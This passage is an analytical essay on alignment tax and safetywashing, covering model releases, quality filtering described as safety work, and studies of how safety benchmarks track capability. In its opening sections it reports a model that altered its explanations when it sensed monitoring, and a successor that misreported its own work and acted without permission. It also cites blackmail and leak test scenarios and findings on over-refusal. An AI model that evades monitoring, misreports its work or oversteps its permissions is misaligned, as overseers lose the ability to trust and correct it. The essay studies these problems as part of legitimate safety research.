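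GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026 as its most capable and best-aligned system, illustrates the problem. On one internal test of how safely models use computers, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4% with Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. In tests of its ability to evade oversight, the model began to recognise when it was being watched and changed its explanations.

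The model has become harder to monitor, which is a loss for developers who read its reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Neither the capability scores nor the 3.4% measures that loss, so someone who looked only at those numbers could call this a negative alignment tax. OpenAI published the finding and said that the model still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. But most customers would notice the better behaviour long before they noticed that the model was harder to monitor.

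### What a benchmark leaves out: the GPT-6.1 Astra delay

GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, shows how much of the alignment tax a capability score can miss. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, probably in both ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so capability tests gave OpenAI no reason to withhold it. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and its greater persistence, which customers want, came with a tendency to act without permission.

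Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) described the decision as a delay, while a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would concentrate on the safety of future models. The difference affects the size of the tax. A delay costs OpenAI the sales it would have made in the meantime. If the model never comes out, OpenAI also loses much of what it spent on the final stages of training, though it can still use what it learned.

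The delay was part of a broader slowdown. In August OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Business Today's *Openai to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese as saying that until training runs meet the new requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

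By November, OpenAI had made the slower pace a policy. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledges that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Some of the delay comes from security work rather than alignment, since OpenAI also rebuilt its research systems to keep models in training off the live internet. The time a model takes to pass alignment tests is a time-to-deployment tax in Leike's sense.

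This tax can outweigh a gain on a benchmark. Suppose an alignment method raises a model's score from 70 to 72, so the performance tax is −2. Making sure the model is safe then takes two extra months. Meanwhile, a less careful competitor that also started at 70 improves by 3 points a month and reaches 76. The aligned model is released 4 points behind its competitor, despite the 2-point gain from the method.

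Conversely, a method that lowers the model's benchmark score by 1 point but lets it pass its alignment tests a month sooner would leave the developer 2 points better off against the same competitor. A developer who compared methods only by score would reject it.

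## When does presenting quality filtering as a safety measure overstate progress?

Presenting quality filtering as a safety measure overstates progress when readers credit it with a safety gain that nobody measured, or that the developer would have got anyway while trying to build a more capable model. Public documents lend some support to this worry. Google has described quality filtering as a way to reduce risk, and the AI company Reflection lists removing duplicate text under safety. The worry doesn't apply to filters that target specific dangers, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic have described.

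If quality filtering counts as alignment work, a developer can report a negative alignment tax after an ordinary clean-up of its training text. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline trained on text of similar quality.

### The argument and the facts it needs

The worry can be set out in five steps:

1. Developers filter text for quality because better text makes a model more capable.
2. They describe the same filtering as safety work.
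3. Readers conclude that the filtering made the model safer.
4. In fact it had no effect on safety, or nobody measured the effect, or the developer would have filtered the text anyway.
5. The developer therefore appears to have made more progress on safety than it has.

Technical reports can show why developers filter and how they describe it, and experiments can show what filtering does. There is much less evidence about what readers conclude, but a table by Stranisci and Hardmeier shows how they could go wrong. It lists BERT, an early Google language model, among filtering strategies for harm reduction because Google trained it on Wikipedia and books. Stranisci and Hardmeier also note that BERT's developers did not consider harmful content at all, but someone who saw only the table could credit Google with a safety measure it never intended.

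The conclusion also depends on what counts as progress. A broad standard would include any reduction in harm, whatever caused it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) counts a technique as safety research only if it improves safety disproportionately to a model's other properties. By that stricter standard, a filter that makes a model more capable and a little safer, as any capability gain might, is not safety progress.

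### What developers write about their filters

Reflection's report on Beam, its first model with publicly available parameters, discusses removing duplicates in two places. In the chapter on training data, it is an ordinary part of preparing the corpus. Reflection first removed exact copies, reducing 245 billion web pages to 97 billion documents. It then removed near-copies, which cut the English web text from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. When two documents matched, Reflection chose which to keep based on source and quality.

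The safety chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the same step again, giving its purpose as "to mitigate memorization risks". A model that has memorized a passage can repeat it word for word, which is a problem if the passage contains someone's address or a copyrighted article. The paragraph gives no figure for how much memorization fell.

Reflection is also open about how it chose its training recipe. It trained a series of small models to test each change, including changes to the data. It adopted a change if the change reliably raised compute efficiency and did no harm to training stability or later test results. Compute efficiency here means

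compute the old recipe would need to predict text equally well ÷ compute the new recipe used

By this measure, Reflection's quality classifier scored 1.35 on general web text relative to the DCLM classifier, meaning that a developer using the DCLM classifier would need 35% more computation to get the same result. This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, since Reflection clearly filtered for quality to get a better model from the same amount of computation.

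Reflection does not call its quality classifiers a safety measure. It tested them on well-written documents about taboo subjects, presumably to check that they scored the writing and not the topic. It also says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that Beam's filtering included little of this.

The safety chapter's introduction is easier to misread. Reflection writes that it combined data filtering with post-training to reduce both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. In its tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures are for the finished model, so they don't separate the effect of filtering from that of post-training. Most of the effect probably came from post-training, in which Reflection trained a separate model on safety and then merged its behaviour into Beam.

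Google's wording is closer to what the argument describes. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and the *Gemini 2.0 Flash* card both mention "quality filtering to mitigate risks and improve training data reliability". Both cards list safety filtering separately, so Google treats them as separate steps, but the phrase doesn't specify which risks quality filtering reduces. The description is fair if Google means the risk of unreliable answers, but a claim that quality filtering reduces the risk of harmful answers needs evidence, because quality filters can leave a corpus with a higher share of harmful text.

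Other Google documents are less open to this reading, though they also contain less information. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* mentions filtering training videos for "compliance, safety, and quality" but gives no purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to an earlier card for the training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier quote the report on Gemma, Google's family of open models, which describes filters that remove "harmful or low-quality content", and they criticize descriptions like this as very generic. Readers can't tell from the quoted phrase how much of the removed text was harmful and how much was only low-quality.

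OpenAI was more specific about its 2025 open-weight model. According to Fortune (2025), the model card says that the company filtered pretraining data for harmful content to improve safety, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic likewise targeted information about weapons. Both are safety filters in the ordinary sense, and that label would be accurate even if they didn't work.

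The second step of the argument is true of some documents, but the examples are a phrase in Google's cards and a paragraph in Reflection's safety chapter. Neither company claims a specific safety gain from quality filtering.

### How a result can grow in the retelling

Researchers can also overstate what filtering achieved when they summarize each other's work. Chen and colleagues reported that their filter cut a model's margin above chance on questions about dangerous knowledge by 33%. They explain in both their summary and main results that this percentage is measured relative to random guessing.

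Robin Young's *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, which proposes that developers filter a corpus repeatedly, restates the result as a 33% reduction in "harmful capabilities" without giving the baseline. A reader could easily think the model became a third less able to help with a weapon. The experiment measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which fell by 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original score. Chen's percentage is a legitimate way to express that fall, but readers need the baseline to interpret it.

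Young proposes training a model on filtered text, using it to filter the text again, and repeating the process. If each round removes a share p of the remaining harmful text, the share left after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. But a developer can't assume that each round will remove the same share. If the first round removed 80% and the second removed half of the rest, 10% would remain. An unchanged filter would catch nothing the second time, because every remaining document has already passed it. The new model has to catch harmful text that its predecessor missed, and Young acknowledges that no experiment has tested whether it would.

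The paper also contains a formula for the most useful text that a developer could lose:

share of useful text lost ≤ share of harmful text removed × (documents that are both useful and harmful ÷ useful documents)

This limit is too low. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 useful documents and 100 harmful ones, with 50 in both groups, and a filter removes 50 of the harmful documents. The formula gives a loss of at most 0.5 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 2.5% of the useful text, but the loss is 5% if all 50 removed documents were also useful. The formula holds if the filter removes useful and useless harmful documents in proportion, but clear, informative ones might well be easier to detect. The paper therefore understates how much useful text filtering could remove, and it also simplifies the evidence for filtering's benefit.

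### Ren and colleagues' test for safetywashing

Ren and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a safety benchmark measures something other than general capability. It has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on a range of capability tests, and rescale each test so that all have the same average and spread. The main analysis covered 26 chat models and 12 tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K.
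2. Find the weighted sum of those scores that varies most from model to model, a method called principal component analysis. This sum is the model's capability score. It captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
3. Give the same models a safety test, and arrange its scores so that higher means safer.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores.

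A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if the most capable model is also the safest and so on down the list, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both tests except that two neighbouring pairs swap places, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

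The table shows some of the results.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
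| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP-Bio | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

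The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA are as closely related to capability as capability tests usually are to each other. Ren's team concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it studied largely track capability and training compute. A developer could raise scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model.

Whether calibration seems to improve with accuracy depends on how it is measured. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. This is because the Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A company could therefore report better "calibration" when its model had only become more accurate.

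Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability, and that researchers design benchmarks for which that correlation is low. They ask developers not to claim improved safety unless safety has improved relative to capability. They don't expect good intentions to be enough. BBQ included clear questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, yet Google DeepMind reported scores on the clear questions as a safety result for Gemma.

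### Objections to the test

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be relevant to safety. If larger models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are less likely to follow dangerous advice, even though the improvement came from scale. Ren and colleagues respond that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on others. That is a sensible view about how to use research time, but the reduction in harm is still real.

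A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, as the paper notes. A test that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero.

A correlation between capability and safety across companies could also reflect their budgets. The most capable models tend to come from the companies with the most money, and those companies may spend the most on safety training too. Capability and safety could then rise together even if a more capable model would be no safer without the extra spending. Most pretraining experiments avoid this problem by changing one thing about one model and measuring both capability and safety.

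Some dependence on capability is also appropriate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that one could reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. Ren's team would agree, since its results show dangerous knowledge rising steeply with capability.

Finally, 26 models is a small sample. If a safety test were unrelated to capability, chance alone would produce a correlation above about 0.4 or below about -0.4 roughly one time in twenty. The correlations for ETHICS and WMDP-Bio are far beyond these limits, but those for CrowS-Pairs and human-written jailbreaks fall within them and are best read as showing no clear relation.

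### What later studies found

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show that small samples of models can mislead. In R-Judge, one of their tests, a model decides whether a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. The share of safe records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with its MMLU score across nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. Two safety tests also appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18.

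R-Judge's main score is F1, which rewards a model for flagging unsafe records but gives no direct credit for clearing safe ones. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by making it flag records more indiscriminately.

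More capable models don't do better on every agent test. Wang and colleagues also used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in these scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44, although they completed ordinary tasks better.

The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to their rankings on capability tests than to their rankings on other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. A developer couldn't use those tests to present a capability gain as safety progress, because the gain would tend to lower the score.

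Tests of refusal were an exception because they measured something distinct from capability. However, models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A high refusal score therefore isn't evidence of better judgement unless the developer also reports over-refusal.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, is more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, and that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. They also found that tests scored by a language model tend to agree with one another, whatever they are supposed to measure. If a developer reports improvements on three safety tests that are all scored this way, the results may be less independent than they look.

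### Do the pretraining experiments pass?

The table matches the safety measures from earlier pretraining experiments with the closest measures in Ren and colleagues' study. The matches are rough because researchers have not calculated a capability correlation for most of the original measures.

| Experiment | Safety measure | Nearest known correlation | Could higher capability explain the improvement? |
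|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests after further training | −0.28 to −0.43, for jailbreaks | Probably not |
| Li and colleagues, safety labels | Finishing a harmful answer that an attacker began | −0.28 to −0.43, for jailbreaks | Probably not |
| *Deep Ignorance* and Chen and colleagues | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88, for WMDP-Bio | No, but lower capability could |
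| Tice and colleagues | Choosing the aligned action from two options | 0.82, for ETHICS | In principle, but capability fell |
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxic output | None | Unlikely, since toxicity filtering lowered capability |

None of these experiments looks like safetywashing. The safety improvements were mostly large, and capability stayed about level or fell. Dangerous knowledge needs the most care. A filter that reduced the model's general capability would also lower its score on weapons questions, and a developer could present that loss, rather than a capability gain, as safety. *Deep Ignorance* and Chen's team both guarded against this by checking general knowledge, and Chen's team also checked harmless chemistry and biology.

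Quality filtering would have more trouble with the test. It tends to raise capability, so some improvement on a benchmark like TruthfulQA should follow without any special effort. A developer could subtract the expected part:

extra safety gain = observed safety gain − (usual safety gain per point of capability × capability gain)

Suppose that, among comparable models, each extra point of capability is associated with 0.8 extra points on TruthfulQA. If quality filtering raises capability by 5 points and TruthfulQA by 4, the model is more truthful, but the safety gain beyond what its capability gain predicts is 4 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. If TruthfulQA rose by 7 points instead, the capability gain would account for only 4 of them, and filtering might explain the other 3.

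### The case for counting side benefits

The best defence of developers is that a safety benefit still counts when it is a side effect. For example, a model is more likely to memorize a passage that appears many times in its training data, so removing duplicates can protect privacy. If a page with someone's phone number appears 500 times in a crawl, deduplication cuts the model's exposure from 500 copies to one. That person benefits equally whether the developer did this for privacy or to save computing power.

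After removing duplicates, Reflection deliberately reused its better data, so the model saw the average piece of text 1.73 times and the average piece of code 2.32 times, still far fewer than 500. But removing duplicates doesn't protect a private detail that appeared only once in the crawl, and reuse exposes the model to it again. Reflection also deleted personal information, which does help protect such details.

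There is also a case for listing steps like quality filtering in a safety report. Someone assessing a model's risks needs to know everything that affects them, including measures the developer would have taken for other reasons. A report that covered only measures requiring a sacrifice, such as lower performance, would give a distorted picture and suggest that safety always requires one.

This defence works when a developer names a particular risk and there is good reason to think the step reduces it. Reflection's sentence about memorization meets that standard reasonably well. "Quality filtering to mitigate risks" doesn't, because the reader can't tell which risk the filtering reduced.

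The defence also doesn't show that safety is catching up with capability. Nearly every serious developer removes duplicates and filters for quality, so these steps don't distinguish careful companies from careless ones. If both steps count as safety work, the whole industry can appear to be investing heavily in safety while doing only what it would do to build the strongest possible model.

### Disclosures that would settle a case

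A developer could settle most disputes by training four small models, with and without each filter. The scores below are invented.

| Training text | Capability score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter | 40 | 20% |
| Quality filter only | 46 | 19% |
| Safety filter only | 39 | 10% |
| Both filters | 45 | 9% |

A developer that published only the top and bottom rows could truthfully say that "data filtering" raised capability by 5 points and cut harmful answers by 11. The middle rows show that the quality filter produced all of the capability gain and almost none of the safety gain. Relative to the quality-matched model, the safety filter cut harmful answers by 10 points and had an alignment tax of 1 point.

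Reflection already trains small models to test changes to its data, and running safety tests on them would take little extra compute. It found that models using fewer than half a billion parameters at a time gave little useful signal, so the tests would need larger models than that. Some tests would also require post-training, and differences of about a point would need repeated runs.

The choice of safety test matters as much as the comparison. For refusals, a developer should report how often each model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. For memorization, it could give each model the openings of training passages and count how often the model completes them word for word. For dangerous knowledge, it should also report results on related harmless knowledge. If a test's correlation with capability is known, the developer should publish it, preferably based on well over 20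 models.

Reporting how accurately a filter classifies documents isn't enough to show that it makes a model safer. Anthropic's prompted Claude classifier performed best among the classifiers Chen and colleagues tried on artificial examples. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining text, the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without filtering. They found the problem only by training and testing a model, and they suspect that the real documents were too unlike the artificial ones.

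Developers publish far less than this. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and copyright. AIAL's *Gemma 4* assessment gave a C to Google's public summary of the model's training data, mainly because the summary made general statements where the template called for detail.

A developer that did publish the comparison could describe its filter accurately in each case:

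| Effect of the quality filter | Accurate description |
|---|---|
| Capability rises and harm doesn't change | Capability work |
| Capability rises and harm falls by about as much as that gain would predict | Capability work with a safety benefit |
| Harm falls by clearly more than the capability gain would predict | Safety progress, whatever the motive |
| Capability rises and harm rises too | Capability work with a safety cost |

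Without such a comparison, a developer can accurately say that it filtered its data for quality, but not that the filtering made the model safer.
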